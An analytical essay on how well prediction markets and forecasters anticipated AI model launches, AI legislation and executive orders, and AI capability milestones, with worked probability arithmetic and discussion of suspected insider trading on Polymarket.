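Eight of these contracts stood at about 90% or more for one outcome, counting confident "no" prices, and only the one for 9 December failed. Even if all eight prices were well calibrated, at least one contract would fail about a third of the time. The table doesn't rule out overconfidence either. If near-certain release prices came true only 85% of the time, eight contracts would still produce one failure or none about two times in three. Three of the eight concern GPT-5.5, so they are close to a single piece of evidence.

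The GPT-6 contracts went wrong in a less obvious way. In July, traders gave a 78% chance of a release by 30 September, then cut it to 36% in August after OpenAI slowed the launch. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases Its Latest Model* (2026). The 30 September contract paid out, but it counts as the failure of a strong favourite because its price had fallen below 50%. Traders who bet against a release by 15 September also lost, although "no" had reached 88%.

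The cases missing from the record are mostly missed deadlines, where collapses in confidence would be found. OpenAI did not release GPT-5 by the Polymarket deadlines of 31 July and 5 August 2025, and Google did not release Gemini 3 by one in mid-October. Struct lists 2,508 traders and $2 million of volume for the July contract, but it shows only the latest trades, not the peak price. OpenAI also postponed its open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, in July 2025, and xAI's Grok 5 missed a target of early 2026. The table omits both because it has no price for them. It omits Gemini 3.5 because a release by 30 June was not a clear favourite on 24 March, when it stood at 39.5%.

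News sites tend to quote a market's price when a launch looks close, so a table built from their reports probably includes too many launches that happened on time. Polymarket's trades are all recorded on a blockchain, so a researcher could recover the peak prices missing from those reports.

The 90% price for GPT-5.2 is uncertain. It comes from *GPT-5.2 Leaks Signal AI's Next War*, a post on Stork.AI that calls 9 December a Monday when it was a Tuesday. The post says the price came from a market on the exact day of release. But Accrue's *What day will OpenAI next release a new frontier model?* shows only $35,000 of trading in that market on 9 December and $437 the day before, which suggests that the market opened at about the time the price fell. The 90% may instead come from a separate contract on a release *by* 9 December, which drew $737,000 from 1,184 traders, according to Struct. If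 the price peaked at 89%, this case was the failure of a strong favourite, not a collapse.

### What a 93% price implies about a delay

On 23 April 2026 Polymarket traders gave GPT-5.5 a 93% chance of release by the end of that day, 98.9% by 30 April and 99.4% by 30 June. These prices also contain a forecast of what would happen if the launch slipped. To find it, divide the extra chance that the later contract covers by the chance that the first deadline passes without a release:

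(98.9 − 93) / (100 − 93) = 5.9 / 7 = 84%

The two contracts imply that if GPT-5.5 had not come out on 23 April, traders would have put the chance of a release in the following week at 84%. The 6-point gap between the contracts shows how long traders thought a delay would last. Miller read it as a sign that they expected an imminent launch, but the 93% figure already shows that.

The estimate is fragile because it divides one small number by another. Miller reports that $930 could move the 23 April contract by five points. If that contract had been at 88% instead of 93%, the implied chance for the next week would have been 91%. At 98%, it would have been 45%, so one trade of that size could have turned a confident forecast into one below even odds.

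The method breaks down when prices are close to 100 cents. The last two prices imply that if OpenAI had also missed 30 April, the chance of a release in the next two months would have been only 45% (0.5 / 1.1). Hardly anyone can have believed that about a model that was about to launch. The cost of locking up money explains these prices better. At the 4.4% a year that Gebele and Matthes estimated, a contract certain to pay on 30 June would have traded at about 99.2 cents, so the actual price of 99.4 cents gives no sign of doubt.

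The 84% also averages over two kinds of delay. Suppose a launch delayed by a minor problem, such as a last-minute bug, has a 95% chance of happening within a week, while one held back for safety testing has a 10% chance. A price of 84% would then mean traders expected 87% of delays to be minor. Once the company explained the delay, the price would move to about 95% or about 10%.

A month earlier, on 24 March, market prices implied a 58% chance that OpenAI would release GPT-5.5 by 30 April and an 89.3% chance by 30 June. Both figures fit a steady chance of about 15% a week. Traders apparently expected a release soon but had no date in mind, whereas by 23 April they did.

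Statisticians call that weekly chance a hazard rate. *Information Leakage at Population Scale* (Nechepurenko, 2026) tested whether it stays constant in Polymarket contracts with deadlines. A constant rate did not fit a mixed group of 57 contracts from 2024 onwards, but it could not be rejected for the 22 that concerned formal regulatory decisions. A single rate may therefore work for similar events and fail when a sample combines fast and slow ones. A model release changes type over time, because it has no visible date for months and then gets a specific one.

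### One delay, many contracts

The GPT-6 ladder shows how unevenly one sudden delay can move the prices for different deadlines. OpenAI introduced Astra on 1 August 2026 without giving a release date or calling it GPT-6. On 7 August it announced that it had slowed the release because it could not rule out that the model had "critical" cyber abilities, meaning that it could find unknown flaws in several well-defended systems and write attacks that exploit them, without human help.

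In Orrery's prices from the following days, a contract on GPT-6's release by 31 August stood at 11 cents, by 30 September at 43 and by 31 December at 84. The September contract had fallen 13.5 cents in a day, while the December one had lost 1.5. So traders still expected OpenAI to release GPT-6 in 2026, but later in the year than they had thought. The prices implied a 36% chance of a release in September if August passed without one.

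The delay lasted 27 days. Traders who had sold the September contract at 43 cents had priced in a much longer one, which was sensible because a company that announces a safety problem doesn't usually know how long it will take to fix. On 19 August, 商傳媒 put the chances at 59% for 15 September and 72% for 30 September, so the price had recovered well before the launch. However, those figures are for "Astra" and the lower ones are for "GPT-6", and a trader who doubted that OpenAI would use the GPT-6 name had reason to pay less for the GPT-6 contract.

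GPT-5.2 slipped by just two days, so the delay affected only one contract deadline. Anyone holding a contract for 13 December was paid. When a press report names a release date, a trader can often get most of the report's value by buying a contract that expires a week or two later, at a slightly higher price.

That margin for error isn't always enough. DeepSeek's V4 missed its reported dates by two months.

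### Who was betting before the launches?

Some traders may have known release dates in advance. In February 2026 Wired reported that OpenAI had dismissed an employee for using confidential information on prediction markets. Fidji Simo, then OpenAI's head of applications, had told staff in an internal message. The company did not disclose the employee's name or the trades, so nobody outside OpenAI can check which prices they affected. Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading* reproduces much of Wired's report.

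The same report cites Unusual Whales, a financial data firm that searched Polymarket's public trading record for suspicious bets on OpenAI. The firm looked at each account's age, its trading history and the size of the bet, and flagged 77 positions in 60 wallets, going back to March 2023. Many of the bets concerned the release dates of GPT-5, the video generator Sora and OpenAI's web browser. In November 2023, two days after the board removed Sam Altman as chief executive, one new wallet bet that he would return. It made more than $16,000 and never traded again.

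The most striking trades came in the 40 hours before the browser launch, when 13 wallets with no trading history bet a total of $309,486 on the right outcome. One person could have owned several of them. Matt Saincome, who runs Unusual Whales, regards the clustering of new wallets as the giveaway.

The evidence is suggestive, but the analysis does not report how many new wallets bet large sums on launch dates that turned out to be wrong. Thousands of people open Polymarket accounts to bet on something in the news, and if 13 new wallets had lost $300,000 on a date that OpenAI missed, nobody would have called them insiders. The amount of money and the short interval make luck an unlikely explanation for the browser bets, but the 77 positions as a whole are harder to judge.

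Over about a week, a handful of accounts trading on GPT-5.2 bet that OpenAI would release a new model by 13 December. Four of them together made more than $13,000, The Information reported. But news reports had already pointed to a launch on 9 December, according to TestingCatalog's *Notion tests unreleased GPT-5.2 model as OpenAI launch nears*, which names The Verge among the sources. A trader who believed those reports and allowed a few days for delay would have placed the same bet and won.

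The shift from one date to another is better evidence. According to the Stork.AI post, the price for 9 December fell to the low single digits overnight on 7–8 December, and at about 4 a.m. the price for 11 December jumped to 87%, though OpenAI had announced nothing. Aigazine later put the 11 December price at about 91%. Traders who were only guessing would have been unlikely to pick the right day so confidently, so somebody trading that night had probably learned of the new schedule.

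Other parties also had reason to know that a launch was close. Notion, which makes office software, was testing an unreleased model under the name Olive Oil Cake, and some users of the coding tool Cursor reportedly had early access. Staff at such companies may not know the exact date, but they can tell that a model is nearly ready. Dubach's *The Absolute Insider Mess of Prediction Markets* describes a data-analysis system that searched Polymarket for suspicious accounts and found several that were "oddly good at predicting OpenAI launch dates", including at least one that traded on nothing else.

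### How much information leaks?

In 2026, three research groups tried to measure insider trading across all of Polymarket. None looked at AI releases separately, and each method would miss some of the people who trade on inside knowledge of those releases.

*From Iran to Taylor Swift* (Mitts and Ofir, 2026) screened more than 93,000 markets from February 2024 to February 2026. It scored each wallet's trading in each market on five signals: bet size relative to other traders' bets, bet size relative to the trader's own other bets, profit, timing, and whether the trading was all on one side. The screen flagged 210,718 wallet-market pairs, which won 69.9% of the time and made about $143 million in unusual profits. That total is probably too low for some purposes because the screen excluded sales and positions below $500.

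Profit is one of the five signals, so the screen would produce a high win rate even if nobody had inside knowledge. Mitts and Ofir report that the win rate was more than 60 standard deviations above chance, but they accept that they can't rule out coincidence or hedging in any single case.

A second team, Gomez-Cram and colleagues, tried to separate skill from luck. For each account, they ran 10,000 simulations that kept what it traded, when and for how much, but randomly chose whether each bet was a buy or a sell. They counted an account as skilled if its real profit beat at least 95% of the simulated ones. About 3.1% of accounts passed, and their trades predicted both the next price movement and the final outcome. When the researchers split the events into two random groups, 44% of the accounts that passed in one group also passed in the other.

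But that test covers only accounts that traded in at least ten events. *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* (Nechepurenko, 2026) points out that this excludes the typical insider, who opens an account, makes one bet and disappears. A separate check for that pattern flagged 1,950 accounts, but nobody knows how many were real insiders.

Nechepurenko's own method, set out in *ForesightFlow* (2026), scores markets instead of traders. It measures how much of the price's total movement happened before the news:

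score = (price just before the news − opening price) / (final value − opening price)

A contract that pays out ends at 100 cents. The GPT-5.5 contract rose from 64 cents a week before launch to 93 cents before the announcement, so its score is 29/36, or 0.81, meaning that about four fifths of the movement came before the news. The score measures how far traders anticipated an event, whatever the source of their information. It doesn't show insider trading in this case, because the price rose after a public leak in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool.

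Deadline contracts can also score negatively just because time passes. If a contract opens at 60 cents and drifts down to 30 as weeks pass without a launch, and the launch then comes as a surprise, the score is −0.75, even though traders were not betting against the truth. Nechepurenko therefore added a correction for the price fall expected even in a well-informed market. The correction matters for any study of documented insider cases, because about seven in eight of the markets involved have deadlines.

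Of 12,708 markets on military action, regulation and company announcements, Nechepurenko could calculate a score for 88, and only 12 of those scores stayed similar when he shifted the assumed time of the news. In an earlier test on 18 contracts about the US conflict with Iran, only one had all the necessary data, according to *Empirical Evaluation of Deadline-Resolved Information Leakage on Documented Polymarket Insider Cases* (2026). That contract's score was −0.33 with one choice of event time and +0.11 with another. Of the 32 markets in publicly documented insider cases, 14 were worded too ambiguously to date the event.

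Before the correction, the median score was negative in every group of markets, so prices had typically moved away from the eventual outcome before the news. The correction brought the median for one group, formal regulatory decisions, close to zero. These figures don't support the idea that secrets routinely leak into prices. But a median can hide exceptions, so information could still have leaked heavily into a few markets, such as those on OpenAI's launches.

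### Does late confidence come from private knowledge?

The timing of informed bets could explain most of the cases above. Weeks before a launch, confident prices may rest on press reports and company hints, which are often wrong about dates. In the last few days, people who know the schedule may start to bet, making the price both confident and accurate.

Prices in markets on AI model releases seem to follow public news fairly well. In July 2026 traders gave GPT-6 a 78% chance of release by 30 September, although OpenAI had announced no date. The price fell when the company made a public statement about safety testing. The price for GPT-5 rose in August 2025 after Altman appeared on a podcast and posted on X, and after leaks to the press, though Digital Money Box also mentions speculation that insiders were behind large purchases from new accounts.

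GPT-5.2 is the best example of how a confident forecast can be either right or wrong. Traders were nearly certain of the release date the press had reported, which was wrong, and then of a date that emerged overnight without an announcement, which was right. The press then began to follow the market. *OpenAI’s GPT-5.2 Could Release on December 11; Early Testing Spotted in Notion*, published by Times of AI, based its new date on the movement in Polymarket's prices.

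Price moves before other launches can be explained without insider trading. The GPT-5.5 contract rose to 93% after the Codex leak, which anyone could read, and its 7-point jump that afternoon came as traders guessed that a livestream was about to start. The Gemini 3 contract stood at about 65% just before its final rise. If people at Google were trading on the launch date, they had left the price about 35% below the full payout.

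Sudden price movements without news can also be misleading. On 24 March 2026, PredictMarketCap reported that the price of a contract on DeepSeek V4 being released by 31 March had jumped 36 points in a day, and concluded that the market had noticed something "before the headlines caught up". V4 came out a month later. The same page lists the contract at 4.9%, so the size of the jump is doubtful, but a trader who bought the contract because they took the jump as a sign of inside information would have lost money.

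Fan and colleagues looked for a general version of this signal in their sample of geopolitical events. Once they knew the current price, no group of accounts helped them predict whether an event would happen within days. If insiders were trading, either the price already reflected it or there were too few of them to detect. The same test might give a different result for AI launches, because many more people know in advance about a product release than about a military strike.

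Private knowledge explains some of the late confidence, but "press" and "insider" are poor labels for the difference. The Verge's date for GPT-5.2 presumably came from someone who knew OpenAI's plan, and the plan then changed, just as Trump's preference for Hassett changed. The price on 8 December was better because it reflected newer information.

When a release is far off, there may be no inside information to leak yet. Polymarket's *GPT-7 released by...?* market gives a 26% chance of release by June 2027 and 76% by the end of that year, on total trading of only $4,679. OpenAI may not know which month it will choose. Prices like these mostly reflect how often the company has released new models in the past, and they are likely to move a long way.

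### What would a ban on insider trading change?

Polymarket's chief executive, Shayne Coplan, told Axios that the site "creates this financial incentive to divulge information to the market". Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* contrasts this with Kalshi, which bans insider trading and had just penalised two people for it. Quartz reported that Kalshi had run more than 200 insider trading investigations.

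Company policy is so far the clearest barrier to AI staff trading on inside information. The usual US insider trading rules apply to securities, and Mitts and Ofir argue that most event contracts are unlikely to qualify as securities. The commodities regulator's anti-fraud rule might cover such trades, but as of March 2026 the regulator had never applied it to prediction markets in a contested case. A bill in Congress would ban trading by officials who hold confidential information, but it would not have covered the bets on OpenAI's browser. Mitts and Ofir want regulators to extend the rules to anyone who breaks a duty of confidentiality, including employees.

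An effective ban on insider trading would make late prices less accurate. Suppose a release contract trades for 60 days. Without insiders, its price stays at 75% and is well calibrated, so its average Brier score is 0.19. With insiders, the price moves in the last two days to 95% for the outcome they expect, and it is still well calibrated. The score for those two days improves to about 0.05, a gain of 0.14. Averaged over all 60 days, the gain is less than 0.005, and the forecast a month before launch is no better.

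Insiders may also make forecasts worse on the other 58 days. Dubach argues that when traders suspect the person on the other side knows the answer, those who post standing offers widen the gap between their buying and selling prices, and ordinary traders leave. Dubach calls this a version of the economist George Akerlof's market for lemons, in which buyers who can't tell good cars from bad ones stop paying for good ones. In the example above, worsening the score by only 0.005 on each of the earlier days would cancel out the insiders' contribution.

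Nobody has measured the size of that effect on AI release contracts. GPT-5.5's market was so thin on launch day that $930 could move it by five points. Dubach's argument predicts this, but many small markets are that thin for other reasons. A useful test would compare daily prices on Kalshi and Polymarket for the same few dozen releases. If insiders matter as much as Coplan suggests, Polymarket's prices should be clearly more accurate in the last two days before launch. If insiders drive other traders away, Kalshi's should be more accurate in the weeks before that.

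A ban would also not stop the leaks. Employees could still talk to reporters, partner companies would still test models early, and traders would still use information from both. Prices would then depend more on press reports, which gave the wrong day in December 2025.

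## How reliable are confident forecasts of AI laws and regulations?

Traders can follow a bill more easily than a product launch, which a company can delay without telling anyone. Legislatures publish their bills and schedule their votes, and governors usually have a deadline to sign or veto, so traders know what has to happen next and roughly when. They still can't be sure of the result, because a veto, a late amendment or a court ruling can undo months of progress in a day. Several of the main AI decisions since 2024 ended in such a reversal, but few had near-certain prices beforehand, so there were almost no true collapses of a confident consensus.

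The figure for SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, comes from Manifold's *Which action will Governor Newsom take regarding SB 1047?*. The figures for New York's RAISE Act come from Manifold's *Status of the RAISE Act in New York on January 1, 2026* and from *Will the State of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE)* (2025) on Good Judgment Open, where volunteers forecast without trading. The Polymarket prices come from Polymarket's *Trump orders federal review of AI model releases by May 31?* and Orrery's *Trump orders federal review of AI model releases by June 30?* (2026).

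| Decision | Who decided | Forecast beforehand | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Governor Gavin Newsom | Veto 77% (Manifold, 20 September 2024) | Vetoed 29 September 2024 |
| Ten-year moratorium on state AI laws | US Senate | No price survives | Removed 99–1 on 1 July 2025 |
| RAISE Act | Governor Kathy Hochul | Becomes law 70%, then 43% (Manifold, 6 and 16 December 2025); 31%, then 59% (Good Judgment Open, last day) | Signed 19 December 2025 |
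| Order against state AI laws | President Trump | No price survives | Signed 11 December 2025 |
| Order for federal review of AI models by 31 May 2026 | President Trump | 12% (Polymarket, 17 May) | No order by then |
| The same by 30 June 2026 | President Trump | 94%, then 60% (Polymarket, 2 and 4 June) | Narrower order signed 2 June |

The only near-certain price in the table is the 94% on 2 June 2026, and almost no money backed it. The RAISE Act became law, but it counts as the failure of a strong favourite because its price fell from 70% to 43% before then. Traders were right about Newsom at 77%. These few priced decisions can't show how often confident forecasts of AI laws fail, and for the unpriced decisions the only evidence is what officials and analysts expected.

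### Three steps at 90% make 73%

Suppose a bill still needs a vote in each chamber and the governor's signature, and each step has a 90% chance if the earlier ones succeed. The chance that it becomes law is:

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729

If a bill has a 90% chance of clearing each of three hurdles, given that it cleared the earlier ones, its chance of clearing all three is about 73%. The fair market price for a forecast that it becomes law therefore starts at 73%, then rises to 81% if the bill passes the first vote and 90% if it passes the second. A starting price of 90% would require a chance of about 96.5% at each step.

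The steps don't have to be independent for the arithmetic to work, but each 90% has to be the chance of that step given that the earlier ones succeeded. If a bill's opponents have already lobbied both chambers and lost, the governor may be more likely to sign than she seemed at the start. Opponents may instead save their effort for the governor, and then a large majority in the legislature is weak evidence about her decision.

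A confident "no" is much easier to justify than a confident "yes". A new bill that must clear five steps, each with an even chance, has about a 3% chance of passing, so a forecaster can put 97% on "no" without a strong opinion about any step. Such forecasts go wrong mainly because sponsors can try again. Supporters of federal preemption, a national law that would override state AI laws, tried to add it to the budget bill in mid-2025 and then to the annual defence bill, whose final text left it out, according to StateScoop's *State AI law moratorium omitted from 2026 defense bill*. Washington Legal Foundation (2026) describes a further attempt in June 2026. If three attempts were independent and each had a 10% chance, there would be a 27% chance that at least one succeeded.

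Manifold's *Federal AI preemption passes by January 3, 2027?*, a market with very few traders, was at 38% on 24 November 2025, before the defence bill's text came out. By March 2026 it had fallen to 24%.

### A veto traders expected and a signature they doubted

SB 1047 aimed to prevent catastrophic harm from the most powerful AI models. California's legislature passed it overwhelmingly in late August 2024, which left Governor Gavin Newsom until 30 September to act. On 17 September he was publicly undecided but expressed concern about the bill's "chilling effect" on open-source developers (Fortune, 2024). Three days later, Manifold traders put the chance of a veto at 77%.

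Before that, a forum thread titled *Why do people think there’s a ~50% chance that Newsom will veto* had questioned a price of about 50%, since Newsom vetoed only about 15% of bills. Moving from 15% to 77% multiplies the odds of a veto by about 19, so traders needed strong evidence that this bill was unusual. They had some evidence, since much of Silicon Valley opposed the bill, and participants in the thread argued that a governor with presidential ambitions would care more than state legislators about technology companies and national Democratic leaders. Newsom signed 18 other AI bills that September, according to MultiState's *California’s Newsom Signs 18 AI Bills But Vetoes SB 1047*, so a forecaster who relied on how he treated AI bills in general would not have predicted the veto.

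Real-money trading data is more limited than it should be. Struct lists 519 traders and $554,000 of volume in Polymarket's contract on SB 1047, but shows only the last trades, at 99.8 cents or more for "no".

Traders betting on New York's RAISE Act also had a governor's deadline to work with, and they did worse. The legislature passed the act, which requires large AI developers to publish safety protocols, in June 2025. Manifold gave it a 70% chance of becoming law on 6 December and 43% on 16 December. Between those dates, the market's creator announced that a near-verbatim copy of SB 53, California's newer and milder AI safety law, would not count. But a copy would have settled the market as "Not approved by the legislature", which stood at 0.9% in Manifold's later prices, so traders were worried about the governor. A simpler Manifold question, *New York State RAISE Act becomes law?*, stood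 at 49% on 16 December.

Hochul signed the bill on 19 December. According to Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026), legislators had agreed to pass amendments in January that would bring the act closer to California's law. This compromise let her sign a bill she disliked, so a veto was less likely than her objections suggested. Traders who considered only whether she would sign or veto may have given the compromise too little weight. Good Judgment Open's crowd gave "yes" a 31% chance a day before its question closed and 59% at the close. The earlier 69% forecast of "no" was a bad miss, though it was one point short of a strong favourite.

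The law's content could also still change after the signature. On 27 March 2026, Hochul signed the amendments, which reduced the penalties and moved enforcement to 1 January 2027 (AI Law Wiki, *New York RAISE Act Amendments (S 8828)*, 2026). Carnegie Endowment (2026) found that the final act copies California's text in many places. A trader who bought "becomes law" because she expected New York to adopt stricter rules than California would have been paid even though her forecast was largely wrong.

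### A 99–1 vote that looked open the day before

On 22 May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing AI regulations for ten years. Budget bills can pass the Senate by a simple majority, but only if their provisions concern the budget. Senator Ted Cruz therefore rewrote the moratorium as a condition for receiving federal broadband money. The Senate's parliamentarian, who advises on its rules, cleared his version on 22 June.

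Even then, the law firm Mintz (2025) called the provision's fate uncertain because several Republican senators still opposed it. Republicans held 53 of the 100 seats, so four could remove it if every Democrat joined them. On 30 June Marsha Blackburn, one of the main opponents, agreed with Cruz to shorten the pause to five years and exempt more state laws. R Street Institute's *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward* welcomed the deal. Blackburn abandoned it within hours and co-sponsored the amendment to strip the moratorium. According to EPIC's *Senate Overwhelmingly Votes to Strike AI State Law Moratorium* (2025), the Senate voted to remove it at about 4:30 a.m. on 1 July. Only Thom Tillis voted against removal.

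The Senate's 99-1 vote to remove the AI moratorium is poor evidence that the outcome was predictable. Once the compromise had failed and removal was certain to win, senators who had wanted the moratorium had little to gain by voting to keep it. The measure had been a priority for Microsoft and Meta, and White House advisers had backed it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025). A day before the vote, a forecast near even odds would have been reasonable.

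Crowds forecast whether the moratorium would pass, but the surviving figures date from after the vote. Good Judgment Open's 97% for "no" had not changed for a month when someone saved the page, and Metaculus opened its question only on 30 June. It would be a mistake to count either as a successful prediction. The vote shouldn't be called a collapse either, because nobody has shown that a market ever gave the moratorium a 90% chance of passing.

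### Orders with a date but no deadline

An executive order is more like a product launch than a law. One person decides, no rule sets a deadline, and that person can change the text or cancel the signing at the last minute.

Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that he would sign an order against state AI laws that week, after a draft had leaked in November. He signed it late on 11 December (LexisNexis, 2025). The signs looked just as strong on 21 May 2026, when *Trump Set to Sign AI Cybersecurity Directive as Soon as Thursday* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reported that he could sign another AI order that day and had invited industry leaders. He pulled that order when technology executives were already at the White House, according to *New AI Executive Order* (Cooper, Cease and colleagues, 2026). David Sacks, his former AI adviser, had phoned him that day to object (Fortune, 2026).

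Polymarket traders did better than the guests. Four days before the cancelled ceremony, they gave a 12% chance that Trump would order a federal review of AI model releases by 31 May. The price was low partly because the contract required a process for reviewing public releases, so a general order on cybersecurity would not have counted. "No", the favourite at 88%, won by two days.

On 2 June Trump signed a narrower version. It told agencies to test advanced models for cyber abilities, with a voluntary 30-day window before release, and ruled out mandatory licensing or preclearance, according to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026). The contract for 30 June reached 94 cents that day, then fell to 69 an hour later and 60 two days later, presumably because traders doubted that a voluntary scheme met the contract's rules.

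This may be a collapse, judging by the price record. Orrery lists a rise of 76 points to 94 cents in one hour and a rise of 51.5 points to 69 cents in the next. Both can be right only if the price dropped to about 17 cents in between, well below the 50% line. The same list has jumps between roughly 20 and 70 cents on other days, which suggests the price was bouncing between a few scattered offers. On 4 June Orrery also put the contract's lifetime trading at $62,100, including $61,100 from the previous 24 hours. So only about $1,000 had changed hands by the time the price reached 94 cents, which makes that price weak evidence of a confident consensus.

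### Which law, which court, which date?

Even a start date written into law can change. The EU's AI Act set 2 August 2026 as the date when most of its duties for high-risk AI systems would begin. When companies asked for a delay in July 2025, a European Commission spokesman told reporters that there would be no pause. That November, the Commission proposed delaying many of those duties until as late as December 2027. The best record of expectations here is the Commission's assurance, which gave no probability, so the reversal can't count as a market collapse. A forecaster could still have noted that the Commission can propose a delay but can't enact one. The European Parliament and the member states' governments have to agree to it before the original date, so a forecast of when the duties will start depends on whether a second law will pass in time.

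In American forecasts, too, the headline can differ from the legal outcome. Trump's December 2025 order could not preempt state laws without Congress (MultiState, 2025). It directed agencies to challenge those laws in court and threaten states' funding. Most of the agencies missed the order's deadline of 11 March 2026, and only the Justice Department acted in time, by setting up a task force in January. A forecast that "Trump orders a halt to state AI laws" could thus have come true while every state law stayed in force.

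The same order fulfilled half of a forecast in the State of AI Report's *Who Gets to Regulate AI in America?*. The report, an annual review by investors, predicted that Trump would issue an order banning state AI legislation and that the Supreme Court would find it unconstitutional. The Court had not ruled by 18 April 2026, when Manifold's *SOAI#10* market stood at 82%. That market resolves according to how the report grades its own prediction, so 82% was not an estimate of how the Court would rule.

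Forecasts of court rulings need the most exact wording, because two courts can reach opposite results on what sounds like one dispute. In 2026 the Pentagon used two different laws to designate the AI company Anthropic a supply-chain risk, after Anthropic had sought assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. In August a federal court in California found one designation to be unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. A federal appeals court left the other designation in force.

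If a forecaster had given Anthropic an even chance in each of the two cases and treated them as independent, she should have put 75% on at least one court ruling against a designation and 25% on both courts doing so. She could have defended 75%, 50% or 25% as an answer to the vaguer question of whether Anthropic would beat the Pentagon in court. The answer can also depend on the date, because a higher court can overturn an early ruling. A contract on the first decision could therefore settle differently from one on the final outcome.

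## Were forecasters too sure that AI would miss milestones it then reached?

Forecasters have often been confident that AI would not reach a capability milestone, such as a test score or a mathematical proof, by a given date. Unlike bills, launches and court rulings, which depend on somebody acting, these milestones depend mostly on whether a model is good enough. In 2022, a group with an excellent forecasting record gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, by 2025. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025.

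### Four misses from 2022

The 2.3% comes from a tournament in which the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) collected predictions from 169 people about threats to humanity. Some were subject experts, and others were superforecasters, people who had been among the most accurate in earlier geopolitical forecasting contests. FRI's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers the 38 of 172 questions that now have answers. The table shows the probability each group gave in 2022 to the actual outcomes of the AI questions.

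| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Gold standard at the Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Superforecasters gave less than a 10% chance to three of the four results, while experts did so only for the Olympiad. If the four questions were unrelated, the chance of all four results would be about 1 in 32,000 using the superforecasters' probabilities and 1 in 500 using the experts'. But all four results depended on how fast language models improved, so the forecasting errors in the table are closer to one mistake than to four separate ones.

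The experts did better on AI, but over all 38 questions the two groups were almost equally accurate. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than the typical individual's, but no more accurate than a simple rule that extended each past trend.

### Forecasts made in 2025 for 2026

Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviewed 18 months of AI forecasts, including his own. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, that AI experts had underestimated it less, and that company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Many of the forecasts come from FRI's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a regular survey of more than 330 specialists and 60 superforecasters, which Todd joined in August 2025.

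| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard maths problems), end of 2026 | 32% (Todd, higher than most of the panel) | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (programming problems), end of 2026 | 23% (Todd, well above the average) | 53% at the end of 2025 |
| Longest software task that a model completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters), 6 hours (Todd) | 3 hours in April 2026 |
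| Share of work tasks done with AI, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

These are central estimates, so they don't show how sure anyone was. Todd also gave ranges, and the outcomes of two of his five formal forecasts fell outside them, both because progress was faster than he allowed. He blames two habits. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often picked a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also read benchmark scores as if every percentage point took the same amount of progress, when going from 2% to 4% takes about as much as going from 10% to 20%.

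A forecast for FrontierMath that extended the 2025 trend would have depended heavily on the starting score. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives a starting score of 2%, or 24% with OpenAI's o3 model included, and a score of 40.7% at the end of 2025. In January 2026, a forecaster could have converted these scores to odds and assumed that the odds would grow by the same factor again that year. Starting from 24%, the odds grew by a factor of 2.2 in 2025, which gives about 60% at the end of 2026. Starting from 2%, they grew by a factor of about 34, which gives 96%. Models reached 94% by September, so the steeper trend was closer, but it counted o3's sudden jump as part of a normal year's growth.

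Manifold traders seem to have been undecided between those two readings. In April 2026 they gave a 35% chance of "yes" on *Will an AI achieve >85% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2027?* That forecast was too low, but it wasn't confident.

Scores rose even faster on ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning in unfamiliar environments. Frontier models scored under 1% when ARC Prize launched it in March 2026. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on a test setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% on the standard one. This jump shows rapid progress, but it counts against a forecaster only if they had made a numerical forecast for the test beforehand.

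### A proof expected in 2035

Forecasters made their largest errors on mathematical proofs. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers answered a survey about when AI would solve one of the hardest unsolved problems in mathematics, and Todd reports that their median answer was about 2054. The standard examples of such problems are the seven Millennium Prize Problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000 and of which mathematicians had solved one. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that 10,000 AI agents had solved another, on the Navier–Stokes equations for the flow of fluids, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*.

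On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers and one of the Millennium problems. The proof is 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several checking programs. Only days before the announcement, the central estimate on Metaculus for a solution had been 2035. Häggström (2026) recalls in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* that the mathematician Terence Tao had suggested 2050 a month before that.

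A median forecast of 2035 implies that a proof in 2026 was very unlikely. If the chance of a proof is the same every year, a median nine years away implies about a 7.7% chance per year (ln 2 ÷ 9), or 0.9% for the last 41 days of 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, warns that many Metaculus users don't keep their forecasts current, so their real expectation was probably somewhat earlier than 2035, but still nowhere near 2026.

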